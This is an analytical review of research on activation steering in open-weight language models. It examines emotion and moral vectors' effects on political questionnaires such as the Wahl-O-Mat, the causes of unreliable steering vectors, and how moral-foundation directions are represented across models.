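Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) come close to a fair comparison between emotions and ethical theories in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They extracted vectors for individual emotions, as in the work on Claude, and used the same protocol to build a vector contrasting deontology with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. They then steered open-weight models with these vectors and asked the models political questions. In Mistral-7B, the emotion vectors changed some political answers, while the moral vector changed the model's moral reasoning but not its political answers.

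Contrastive methods could isolate an abstract value better than an emotion. For example, a moral vector that changes only moral reasoning isolates its concept better than a joy vector that also changes a model's view of tax policy.

The study's abstract gives the main numbers but omits most of the design. It reports that a diagnostic "clears" the emotion vectors in Mistral but does not explain what the diagnostic measures or what would count as failing it. It does not describe the contrast texts either, so readers cannot rule out that one-sided wording affected the moral vector. It also omits the layers, the steering strengths, the size of the emotion effects and any comparison with random vectors. The random-vector comparison matters because vectors for unrelated targets, such as hallucination, can also shift a model's political views.

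### Single answers and party rankings

The main political test was the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. Voters agree, disagree or stay neutral on policy statements, called theses, that the parties have already answered. According to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the tool computes a match percentage for each party, and these percentages give a ranking. The edition for the 2025 federal election has 38 theses, including one on a minimum wage of 15 euros and one on military support for Ukraine.

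In Mistral, positive emotions pushed answers on individual theses to the left and negative emotions to the right, but the party rankings stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias affects concrete policy questions rather than partisan identity.

The scoring suggests a more mundane explanation. Suppose a model matches party A on 28 of the 38 theses and party B on 22. Changing an answer can affect their order only if the two parties disagree on that thesis. Leaving neutral answers aside, each change in B's favor moves one match from A to B, so B needs four to move ahead. Steering could therefore shift several answers in a consistent direction without changing the ranking.

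Larger shifts do change it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on left-coded data moved models closest to Die Linke. One model trained on right-coded data came closest to the FDP, and another to the rightmost party in the Bundestag. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) found a similar gap between tasks. Steering along ideological directions carried over to detecting political bias but had limited effect on simulated voting.

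Even the leftward push might not be political. The forum post *The Geometry of Yes* reports that steering toward positive emotions made two larger models, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, more sycophantic. If positive vectors make Mistral agree with more theses, its answers will appear to move left on any questionnaire where "agree" is more often the left-wing answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) points out that the widely used Political Compass Test is not balanced in this respect.

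Separating the left-wing theses from the right-wing ones would help settle this. A real move to the left should raise agreement with the left-wing theses and lower it with the right-wing ones, whereas a general tendency to agree would raise both. The abstract doesn't include this breakdown. As with Claude's preferences, valence alone could also produce this pattern.

### Why locked answers cannot test the effect

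The emotion result comes from Mistral alone because the other two models hardly varied their answers. Of the 38 theses, Qwen-2.5-7B gave locked answers on 89% and Gemma-2-9B on 95%, which leaves four answers that can change in Qwen and two in Gemma.

Steering may still have an effect inside the model when the answer is locked. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of "agree" by 1. A model that starts with a 55% probability of agreeing ends at 31%, so its preferred answer changes. With the same shift, a model that starts at 99.9% ends at 99.7% and keeps its answer. Measuring the answer probabilities, as Khan and colleagues did for sentiment, would detect both changes.

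Party rankings are even less informative in these models. If steering flipped both of Gemma's movable answers, no party's match would change by more than about five percentage points. The abstract's wording suggests that all 84 conditions were run on Mistral, but any run on Qwen or Gemma would have kept the same party rankings almost regardless of the steering's effect.

Answers that look fixed may still change under a stronger intervention. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), models chose the neutral option for 38% of questions by default, but for less than 1% when the prompt set an extreme authoritarian or libertarian frame. Qwen and Gemma may therefore be able to give other answers that the emotion vectors did not produce.

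### The moral vector on its own test

In Mistral, steering with the deontology–consequentialism vector shifted moral reasoning in the predicted direction. The per-scenario slope was −0.50 (p = 0.011), and the correlation between steering strength and moral stance was −0.97. The abstract calls this test a "probe", but it seems to be a set of moral scenarios rather than a linear classifier.

The correlation shows that the model's stance changed steadily with strength, but not that it changed much. Average stances of 0.02, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −0.02 at five evenly spaced strengths would give a perfect correlation of −1. The slope measures the size of the change, but the abstract doesn't give the units of either scale. The p-value is moderate evidence, because a standard correction for five comparisons would raise it to 0.055 and it is unclear how many layers and strengths the researchers tried.

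The vector had no effect on Gemma's answers to the moral scenarios. Those answers may be as fixed as its political ones, the layer or strength may have been wrong, or the model may have no single direction that separates the two theories. Because the vector didn't change Gemma's moral reasoning, it can't be used to test whether that reasoning affects the model's political answers. The abstract gives no moral result for Qwen.

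In Mistral, the vector worked on the scenarios but did not transfer to the Wahl-O-Mat or to the other political instrument, which appears to have been a political-compass test.

Even when extracted with the same protocol, the moral vector may be shorter than the emotion vectors, since it comes from a direct contrast between two theories. If so, a given strength α moves the hidden state less with the moral vector than with an emotion vector, unless the researchers rescale all vectors to the same length.

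### Whether ethical theory settles the political questions

The vector may have failed to transfer because it captured something narrow, such as the typical phrasing of moral dilemmas. But even a perfect vector might leave most Wahl-O-Mat answers unchanged. A consequentialist who cares about welfare supports a 15-euro minimum wage if it does more good than harm, which depends on its effects on jobs and prices. A deontologist might support it because very low pay exploits workers, or oppose it because it interferes with free contracts. Few election questions divide the theories as clearly as whether the state may shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground.

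In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether moral values given in a prompt affect models' political answers. They prompted 12 models, including the same version of Mistral-7B, to endorse or reject a moral value and then gave them the Political Compass Test. Its 62 propositions place a respondent on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. One version of the prompt conveyed the model's moral views through answers to a moral questionnaire. Another just stated that the model strongly endorsed or rejected the value.

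The table shows the average difference between endorsing and rejecting each value, with the economic shift first. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or toward authoritarianism. The agreement score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the models agreed in the direction they moved. Twelve random directions would score about 0.26 on average.

| Moral value | Shift from questionnaire answers | Agreement | Shift from a stated position | Agreement |
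|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | +2.35, +1.95 | 0.75 | +1.29, +1.03 | 0.22 |
| Deontology | −1.49, −0.68 | 0.36 | −2.15, +0.89 | 0.44 |
| Care | −5.76, −3.67 | 0.57 | −7.26, −5.47 | 0.74 |
| Authority | +2.90, +6.80 | 0.87 | +2.91, +9.12 | 0.96 |

Questionnaire answers endorsing utilitarianism moved the models fairly consistently to the right and toward authoritarianism, while those endorsing deontology tended to move them the other way. We might therefore expect a good consequentialist vector to change Mistral's compass score, so the null result on that test is some evidence against the vector.

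The evidence is weaker when the prompt only names the theory. For utilitarianism, the models agreed on a direction no more than chance would predict. The questionnaire version used six scenarios based on historical events, and some of the shift may come from those events rather than the theory. But Yuan and colleagues report that their effects also hold with other questionnaires for the same moral value, which makes this less likely. Care and authority moved the models more than twice as far as either theory in both versions, so some moral values bear on these political questions more than others.

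Results on the compass may not carry over to voter-advice questions or real policy choices. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared eight leading models on Smartvote, a Swiss voter-advice questionnaire, and on questions from actual Swiss referendums. On Smartvote, the models tended to agree less with parties further to the right, with an average rank correlation of −0.77. On the referendums, the average was +0.34, and no single model's correlation was statistically significant. A change in the answer scale explains part of the drop in agreement with individual parties, but the correlation's change of sign does not depend on it.

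The failure on the Wahl-O-Mat is thus weak evidence of a bad vector. A better test would first prompt Mistral to answer each policy question as a strict deontologist and then as a consequentialist, to find the questions where the moral theory changes its answer. If the vector still could not change the answers to those questions at a strength that changes moral reasoning, a bad vector would be the more likely explanation.

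### Four political dimensions instead of one

Testing for a shift to the left or right also assumes that "left" and "right" are single concepts. France's National Front, often described as far right, has supported left-leaning economic policies. A vector built from one left–right contrast may therefore mix views on the economy, immigration, civil liberties and religion.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted models to write as different US lawmakers and trained probes to predict the lawmakers' scores on a single axis, a standard measure of ideology. The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets. This shows that the probes generalize, but it doesn't show which political differences they pick up.

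Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, built separate vectors for four dimensions:

- Economic: equality versus market
- Diplomatic: global versus national
- Civil: liberty versus authority
- Society: progress versus tradition

Researchers collected 970 headlines from AllSides, a news site, and had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about them. They used these statements to learn vectors in eight open-weight models with three methods: difference in means, PCA and linear probes.

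A single-axis probe did reasonably well on statements like those used to train it, but was less accurate on questions from two political quizzes. The four separate probes stayed accurate on the quiz questions, which is the best evidence for separating the dimensions. In Mistral, linear probes averaged 95% accuracy on statements like the training ones, compared with 89% for the difference in means and 54% for PCA. Guessing would give 50%.

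Wording could explain part of this accuracy. GPT-4o wrote the statements from lists of concepts such as "wealth redistribution" on one side and "flat tax" on the other. A lexical baseline would show how much these phrases contribute, but Hu and colleagues don't report one. GPT-4o did not write the quiz questions, so they are a partial check, but they may use much of the same political vocabulary.

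The claim that the vectors are disentangled is also less secure than it looks. In Llama3-8B, the PCA vectors for economic equality and civil authority had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. Both pairs of vectors came from the four-dimensional data, so separating the data did not prevent the confound at layer 8, and the improvement came with depth.

Low similarity between vectors doesn't guarantee that they steer independently. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along one of two cultural axes consistently moved models along the other. Countries' scores on the two axes correlate at 0.47 in survey data, so some of this coupling may reflect how values occur together in the real world.

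The steering examples from Mistral are relevant to the locked answers in Qwen and Gemma. When Hu and colleagues steered Mistral to the right on whether to tax the rich more, its intermediate layers favoured the word "negative". In the last two layers, "subject" replaced it, which can lead to an answer that the question is subjective. The hidden states had moved in the intended direction, but the model was no longer about to express that opinion. These are only individual examples. The useful range of steering strengths can also be narrow. On a question about inheritance, a rightward push of strength 2 produced enthusiastic support, while 2.5 produced repetitive nonsense.

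Scoring the Wahl-O-Mat by dimension would make the emotion and moral results easier to interpret. Positive emotions might move answers on immigration to the left without changing answers on taxes. A moral vector might move economic answers to the right and civil-liberties answers equally far to the left. On a single left–right score, those shifts would cancel, and the vector would appear not to transfer.

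## Why some behaviours steer more reliably than others

The moral vector in the previous section shifted Mistral's moral reasoning but had no effect on Gemma's. It is hard to tell why from a single vector, but other studies have applied one method to dozens of behaviours. In these studies, reliability depends heavily on how consistently the contrastive pairs differ. Abstract targets do somewhat worse on average, with many exceptions.

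### Answers that move the wrong way

Early work on steering vectors mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each question separately, using contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets. Most of the datasets were sets of questions that a language model had written to test for one trait or opinion, such as narcissism or a belief in deontology. The main models were the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B.

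Before a model picks its next token, it gives each candidate a raw score called a logit. The log-odds of a behaviour is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Tan and colleagues steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the log-odds, and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, when it was meant to make it more likely.

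Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half the questions had negative slopes. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain this, because a new search on the worst datasets found almost the same best layers.

The answer format explains part of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter marked the behaviour and, in yes-or-no datasets, whether "Yes" or "No" did. Even so, the models were easier to steer toward some answers than others, with a general tendency to favour "Yes". Counterbalancing removes the answer word's effect from the average difference in activations only if that effect is equal and opposite in the two halves of the data. For example, the difference might be (1, 3) when "Yes" marks the behaviour and (1, −1) when "No" does, where the first coordinate represents the behaviour and the second the answer word. The average is then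 (1, 1), and half of its squared length comes from the answer word.

Steerability scores in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each behaviour had only one set of questions, so the correlation doesn't show that some behaviours are inherently hard to steer. Badly written questions about utilitarianism, for example, could produce a weak vector in both models.

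### Agreement among the training pairs

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the hidden states of the training pairs. Braun used 36 of the same datasets and the Llama-2-7B chat model, built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Three of the datasets concern ethical theories: deontology, utilitarianism and average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average welfare instead of the highest total. Each contrasts accepting a theory with not accepting it, so none can show whether a vector separates one theory from another.

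Braun measures reliability by the share of test questions on which steering lowers the log-odds of the target behaviour. A vector with no systematic effect would lower them on around 50% of questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets and was about a third overall. On the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the log-odds by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the type of training prompt, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by 8 to 23. Yet steering moved 9.5% to 22.5% of the answers on those datasets the wrong way.

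One predictor of reliability is *directional agreement*, which Braun computes as the average cosine between the steering vector v and each training pair's difference in hidden states, Δᵢ. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way, and both correlations were statistically significant.

If all the pairs differed in the same direction, v would be as long as a typical Δᵢ. The more their directions vary, the more the differences cancel out when averaged, and the shorter v is. In the most steerable datasets, a typical Δᵢ was about twice as long as v, and in the least steerable, more than four times as long. When all the differences have about the same length, directional agreement equals ‖v‖/‖Δ‖, so these ratios correspond to agreement of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical pair therefore differs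 in a direction about 60 degrees from the steering vector.

Agreement between pairs can be low even when the steering vector is right. Counterbalanced wording cancels in the average, but it still moves each pair's activation difference away from that vector. This probably explains some of the disagreement in Braun's data, since the answer that marks the behaviour changes from question to question.

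High agreement between pairs does not mean that the vector is correct either. Braun also built vectors from pairs of prompts that put an instruction before the question, one encouraging the behaviour and the other discouraging it. When these prompts left the answer blank, the pairs agreed so closely that ten usually gave almost the same vector as 500 (cosine above 0.95), probably because every pair in a dataset shared the same instructions. Yet these vectors were no more reliable. Across Braun's seven prompt types, 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way, though the test format may have favoured vectors built without instructions.

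Persona instructions for an ethical theory give every contrastive pair the same definition of that theory. The pairs' activation differences will therefore agree closely whether the vector represents the theory, the wording of its definition or a general request for moral reasoning.

### Separation between the two sides

Braun's other main predictor is how well the positive and negative hidden states separate along the steering vector. This is measured by d′, the distance between the two sets' averages divided by the typical standard deviation within each set. If both sets follow a bell curve of the same width, a cut-off halfway between the averages misclassifies 31% of the states at d′ = 1 and 2% at d′ = 4. Steering was more reliable on datasets with a higher d′. This makes sense, because when the two sets overlap heavily, a state moved along the vector could still represent either behaviour.

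Trained classifiers found directions with little or no overlap even for the less steerable datasets. This is very weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly along a direction other than the mean difference, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 hidden states and then measured the overlap on the same states. In 4,096 dimensions, a plane can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

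Braun notes that these are correlations. Agreement and separation could both result from something else, such as whether the model has a single linear direction for the behaviour.

### When one direction is not enough

Steering adds the same vector to every hidden state. This constant shift is easy to estimate, but Braun argues that it is too simple for many behaviours. It works well only if the difference between paired activations has roughly the same direction and size across pairs. The size varied to a similar degree in steerable and unsteerable datasets, so inconsistent direction is the more likely problem. A more flexible transformation could move different states in different directions, but it would need more data and could overfit.

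Suppose a model represents short-sightedness about money differently from short-sightedness about health, so that the hidden states in half the contrastive pairs differ by (1, 2) and those in the other half by (1, −2). The steering vector is the average difference, (1, 0), and adding it moves neither kind of hidden state to where it should go. If the model's answer depends mostly on the second coordinate, the vector will have almost no effect. Tan and colleagues also suggest that some unsteerable datasets mix behaviours that the model represents separately. Deontology might be such a mixture, since it covers promises, lying, rights and the treatment of people as means.

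*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the thesis, leaves open another explanation, that the training data may fail to bring out a direction that exists. The thesis argues tentatively against this, because vectors from different types of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. But all seven types reuse the same questions, so a flaw in the questions would affect all of them.

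Some evidence suggests that a different contrast can help. Wang and colleagues also used their clue lists to steer Llama-3.1-8B toward refusing harmful requests. A language model scored the answers from 0 (no refusal) to 2 (clear refusal). The average was 0.46 without steering, 1.36 with contrastive activation addition and 1.66 with vectors from clue lists. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, the average was 0.58 with contrastive activation addition and 0.28 with clue lists. Results for honesty were similar, but these are only two behaviours in one model, and the researchers chose the contrasting words by hand.

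### How many pairs a subtle distinction needs

A small difference between two concepts is also harder to estimate. Let the true difference have length δ, and let each pair add independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of D dimensions. Averaging n pairs reduces the noise variance to σ²/n per dimension, so the remaining noise has a squared length of about Dσ²/n. The expected cosine between the estimated vector and the true difference is then about

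1/√(1 + Dσ²/(nδ²))

With D = 4,096 and made-up values of σ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the expected cosine is 0.17 for 32 pairs and 0.70 for 1,000. Halving δ quadruples the number of pairs needed to reach the same cosine. A between-framework contrast may therefore need far more data than a contrast between one theory and a neutral request.

Braun's datasets are much less noisy than the illustration. A typical pair difference is 32 times as long as the true difference in the illustration, but only two to somewhat over four times as long in the thesis. The texts in each of Braun's standard pairs share a whole question and differ only in the answer token. Pairs of freely written moral arguments differ in many more ways, so their noise level is probably between the two.

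With a ratio of four, the formula gives an expected cosine of 0.93 for 100 pairs and 0.95 for 150. Braun found similar values by comparing vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The samples came from the same 500 pairs, which makes the match look slightly better than it is.

With 250 pairs, the formula gives 0.97, so noise can hardly explain why some of Braun's vectors steer badly. Those vectors are accurate averages of differences that point in different directions. More pairs of the same kind would not make the differences more consistent or remove a difference in wording that is constant across pairs.

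### Concrete and abstract words

Wang and colleagues' 15 nouns allow a more direct test of abstractness, because the same procedure produced every vector. The scores given earlier came from sentences that would normally continue with a neighbouring word, such as "hospital" when the target is "clinic". The researchers also tried sentences that already suggest the target, such as one about booking a routine vaccine appointment. GPT-4o scored both sets, giving 1 for a partial shift toward the target and 2 for a clear one.

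In Llama-3.1-8B, "clinic" (1.68) and "bank" (1.63) scored highest on the sentences that already suggest the target, well ahead of "moral" (1.18), "belief" (1.02) and "luck" (0.99). But the abstract nouns "negligence" (1.48), "betrayal" (1.37) and "guilt" (1.31) all scored higher than the concrete nouns "airport" (1.27) and "machine" (1.21). In Qwen-2.5-7B, each of the five concrete nouns scored higher than all ten abstract ones.

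The table separates abstract nouns about wrongdoing or responsibility from the other abstract nouns and gives the average score for each group. "Moral" is in the second group because its main neighbouring word was "lesson", which suggests the moral of a story.

| Target nouns | Llama, target already suggested | Llama, neighbour suggested | Qwen, target already suggested | Qwen, neighbour suggested |
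|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, clinic, teacher, airport, machine | 1.45 | 0.73 | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| Guilt, blame, betrayal, negligence, responsibility, fault | 1.30 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Belief, luck, ambiguity, moral | 1.03 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

Words for wrongdoing and responsibility steer better than the other abstract words in every column. When the sentence suggests a neighbouring word, they steer almost as well as the concrete nouns, especially in Llama. This is arguably a better test than using sentences that suggest the target itself. Wang and colleagues kept a sentence only if the unsteered model produced the intended word in at least 60% of samples, so steering can change little when that word is already the target.

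Differences in vector length may explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers used the same steering strength for every noun in a given model, so longer vectors changed the model's activations more. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a model. On sentences that already suggested the target, perplexity in Llama rose by 0.25 to 0.28 for "bank", "clinic" and "negligence", but only by 0.10 to 0.12 for "ambiguity", "belief" and "luck". Longer vectors for the first three nouns would explain both their higher scores and the greater damage.

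Other features of the study could hide a larger gap. Wang and colleagues discarded contrasts that a linear probe could not separate well, and the abstract nouns generally had lower probe scores. Removing this filter cut the average score over all 15 nouns from 1.28 to 0.84. This result supports Braun's link between separation and steering by changing the training data rather than by reporting a correlation. The scores for abstract nouns are also less certain, because GPT-4o agreed least with human raters on words such as "belief" and "ambiguity".

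### Free text and the comparison with prompting

Most of these results come from multiple-choice answers or short completions. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families while they summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. They built each vector from 100 contrastive samples. Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries, but it usually produced toxic text only at strengths above 2, where quality was already deteriorating badly.

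Toxicity has easily recognised vocabulary and is not especially abstract, but steering a model towards it can still fail. Braun and colleagues think the likely cause is safety training, which teaches models to avoid toxic text. A vector can therefore fail even if its direction is correct, because the model's training works against the behaviour.

A steering vector has little practical value if a prompt works just as well. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for an optimistic tone raised this to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. For readability, prompting was better at making the text more complex, and the two methods were about equally good at simplifying it.

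In larger models, prompting was as effective as steering. Prompting also had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, while strong steering caused repetition and invented facts. Sentiment vectors were more likely than readability vectors to make a model invent facts that fitted the intended tone. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality, and could even produce toxic summaries without the text breaking down completely.

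## Moral foundations in fourteen models

Moral foundations are values, but like emotions, they arise in familiar situations, such as a stranger mocking a cancer patient or a player betraying the team. If abstractness were the main obstacle for contrastive methods, these values should be easier to isolate than a whole ethical theory. Researchers built vectors for five foundations in 14 models. Care and sanctity were fairly distinct, but the vectors barely distinguished loyalty from authority.

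### The five foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, holds that human morality rests on several separate intuitions instead of one principle. The standard version has five:

- Care: sensitivity to suffering and the wish to protect others from harm
- Fairness: justice, reciprocity and the punishment of cheating
- Loyalty: standing by one's group and condemning betrayal
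- Authority: respect for leaders, traditions and social order
- Sanctity, or purity: keeping body and soul clean, and disgust at degradation

According to the theory, each foundation evolved in response to a different problem. Sanctity, for example, grew out of defences against pathogens and parasites, according to the summary in *IROTE* (2025), a paper on giving language models human-like traits. Care and fairness form the "individualizing" group, which protects individuals, and the other three form the "binding" group, which holds communities together. Earlier research cited in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that liberals tend to score higher on the first group and conservatives on the second.

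The grouping is clear in some human data. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, report correlations between foundation scores for 1,282 Norwegians. Care and fairness correlate at 0.61 and the binding foundations correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, but correlations across the two groups are only 0.08 to 0.37. A rival theory reduces all moral judgment to perceived harm. If a language model organised moral texts that way, its vectors for the five foundations should largely coincide.

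### Vectors from one-sentence vignettes

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They started with a published set of short scenarios and used GPT-5-mini to write more, for a total of 1,325. Each scenario is a single sentence describing something an observer might see, such as a man snickering at a bald cancer patient. Besides the five moral foundations, the scenarios cover a sixth category, social norms, which consists of breaches of convention that are odd but not immoral.

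Each foundation's vector is the mean last-token activation on its vignettes minus the mean on either the social norms or other foundations. Only subtracting the mean for other foundations should remove most of what moral violations share. Because the care vignettes describe cruelty, the care vector points toward scenes where care is at stake, rather than from cruelty toward kindness.

Yu and colleagues checked the length and sentiment of the vignettes but report no lexical baseline. Loyalty vignettes average 14.7 words and social-norm vignettes 11.9, with standard deviations under 2, though the paper calls the average lengths comparable. If the lengths are normally distributed, word count alone would be enough to distinguish these two categories about 80% of the time. Yu and colleagues also instructed GPT-5-mini to leave authority roles and in-groups out of the emotional-harm vignettes. This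 keeps the foundations conceptually separate, but it probably also makes words for bosses and group members a sign of the other foundations.

A test on Reddit posts guards against some of this, because people wrote the posts and other people labelled them. Yu and colleagues projected the posts onto each vector and measured the gap between posts about that vector's foundation and non-moral posts, in units of the spread within each group. In the base models, the gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across 35 combinations of model and foundation. The median gap was highest for authority (0.39) and lowest for loyalty (0.24).

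These gaps are modest. At the median, a random authority post has a higher projection than a random non-moral post about 61% of the time, and a random loyalty post does about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Yu and colleagues used the same posts to choose the best layer for each combination, and considered only layers where the gap had the right sign. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, on average a third of the layers had the wrong sign. Instruction tuning lowered that to 4%.

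The test also doesn't show that the vectors are specific to their foundations. Each vector contrasts moral violations with breaches of convention, so a single direction for moral content in general could separate all five kinds of post from the non-moral ones.

### Near-linear shifts on a questionnaire

To test steering, Yu and colleagues used the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, on which respondents rate statements from 1 to 5. They added a vector to one layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt and calculated the average rating from the probabilities of the five answers. The vector was at most 20% as long as a typical hidden state at that layer.

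In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the target foundation rose almost linearly as steering strength increased from −20% to +20%. Steering did little damage, lowering accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested on it.

The straight lines are weaker evidence than they look. Almost any smooth quantity changes in proportion to the size of a small push, so a random vector should also give a nearly straight line, sloping up in some layers and down in others. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest upward slope among those with a good linear fit. Random vectors might often pass the same test when there are dozens of layers to choose from, and the study includes no random-vector control.

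The size of the effect also varies widely. The reported slope for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.41 in the base version and 1.42 after instruction tuning, so the strongest push raised the tuned model's score by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The base version of Mistral-7B has a slope of 0.13, which amounts to less than 0.03 points for the same push. In the tuned Llama model, a push along the care vector had nearly six times the effect of an equally long push along the authority vector.

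Yu and colleagues also replaced each vector with the sum of the ten SAE features most similar to it. In 17 of 20 cases across four models, the features changed the score more steeply than the original vector did, with the layer chosen separately for each method. But in the tuned Llama model, the features lowered knowledge accuracy by about 3.4 points at full strength, compared with at most 0.6 for the original vectors. The features also share some of the vector's confounds, because they were selected for their similarity to it.

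GPT-5.1 interpreted each feature by describing the web passages that activated it most, and human experts checked the descriptions. Some features fit their foundation well, such as a care feature that responds to graphic descriptions of suffering. Others fit loosely, including authority features for mentions of governments, the founding of institutions and the word "assistant" in job titles, and a care feature for low-calorie food.

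GPT-5.1 could not confidently assign any feature to loyalty, yet the features selected for loyalty raised the loyalty score in the tuned Llama model. Yu and colleagues suggest that the sample of 50,000 documents was too small to reveal what those features do. A model may also be able to rate loyalty statements higher without a loyalty feature.

### Which foundations stand apart

Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as partly disentangled in their abstract but "highly separable" in their introduction. The best evidence on this comes from their pairwise comparisons. For each pair of foundations, they contrasted the two sets of vignettes and measured how well the resulting vector separated Reddit posts with those two labels.

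Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, with gaps from 0.06 to 0.27. Sanctity was distinct from both in 12 models. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.82 between sanctity and authority but only 0.07 between loyalty and authority. If the projections follow bell curves of equal width, the sanctity–authority vector would rank a random pair of posts correctly about 72% of the time, and the loyalty–authority vector about 52%, where chance is 50%.

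Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups it with care. Overall, care is on one side, sanctity is on the other, and fairness, loyalty and authority are close together in between. This supports care and sanctity as separate foundations in most of the models, but gives almost no support for separating loyalty from authority. The evidence for separating fairness is intermediate. "Highly separable" is therefore too strong a description of the five foundations as a set.

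Yu and colleagues also interpret their results as support for the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions. The three loose groups are evidence against a model having a single moral direction. But texts about sanctity often mention bodies, dirt and religion, so they could stand apart because of their subject matter. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues warn against treating the geometry as a direct test of whether moral foundations theory describes human morality.

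The small gap between loyalty and authority may reflect the vignettes more than the models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the loyalty vignettes average +0.21 and the authority vignettes −0.19, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. A vector that contrasts them may therefore partly capture sentiment, which would help little in sorting Reddit posts. The models could distinguish loyalty from authority along some other direction. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that training rewards compliance and so draws fairness, loyalty and authority together. Instruction tuning can't fully explain the small gap between loyalty and authority, because the base models show the same gap.

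A 2023 revision of the theory may explain the result for fairness. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) groups equality with care, but proportionality with loyalty and authority. If most of the fairness texts concern cheating and unearned rewards, their closeness to authority would be less surprising. Yu and colleagues average the two kinds of fairness into one score, so their results can't show whether this explanation is right.

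### What the foundation directions share

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures the angles between foundation directions more directly, in three OLMo models. It adds a sixth foundation, liberty, and uses 40 sentence pairs for each foundation. Each pair contains a moral sentence and a neutral one matched for length, structure and topic. The directions are the weights of linear probes trained on 32 of the pairs.

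In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.23 to 0.27 in the layers where the directions were reliable. They are clearly different directions, but they have something in common. For k vectors of length 1 with average cosine c, the part common to all of them holds a fraction

(1 + (k − 1)c)/k

of the squared length. For two vectors, this is the (1 + c)/2 from the first section. For six vectors with a cosine of 0.26 it is 38%, compared with 17% for six unrelated ones.

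Reblitz-Richardson then built six non-moral directions in the same way, for concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment. Their average cosine was 0.013, so the method itself doesn't create the common component. But when six non-moral directions all used the same set of neutral sentences as a baseline, their average cosine rose to 0.53. Vectors that subtract a common baseline are therefore similar partly because of that baseline. This also applies to Yu and colleagues' contrasts with social norms.

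The foundations may share moral content, or they may share only the emotional charge that most moral statements carry. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the comparison that would settle this, which requires several kinds of emotional but non-moral text, each paired with matched neutral text.

The table compares four pairs of foundations. The cosines come from layer 7 of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model.

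| Pair | Correlation in Norwegians' scores | Yu and colleagues, 14 models | Cosine in OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | 0.67 | Small gap in all 14 | 0.33 |
| Care and fairness | 0.61 | Wider gap than fairness and authority in 12 | 0.26 |
| Fairness and authority | 0.08 | Smaller gap than care and fairness in 12 | 0.29 |
| Sanctity and authority | 0.65 | Sanctity stands apart in 12 | 0.30 |

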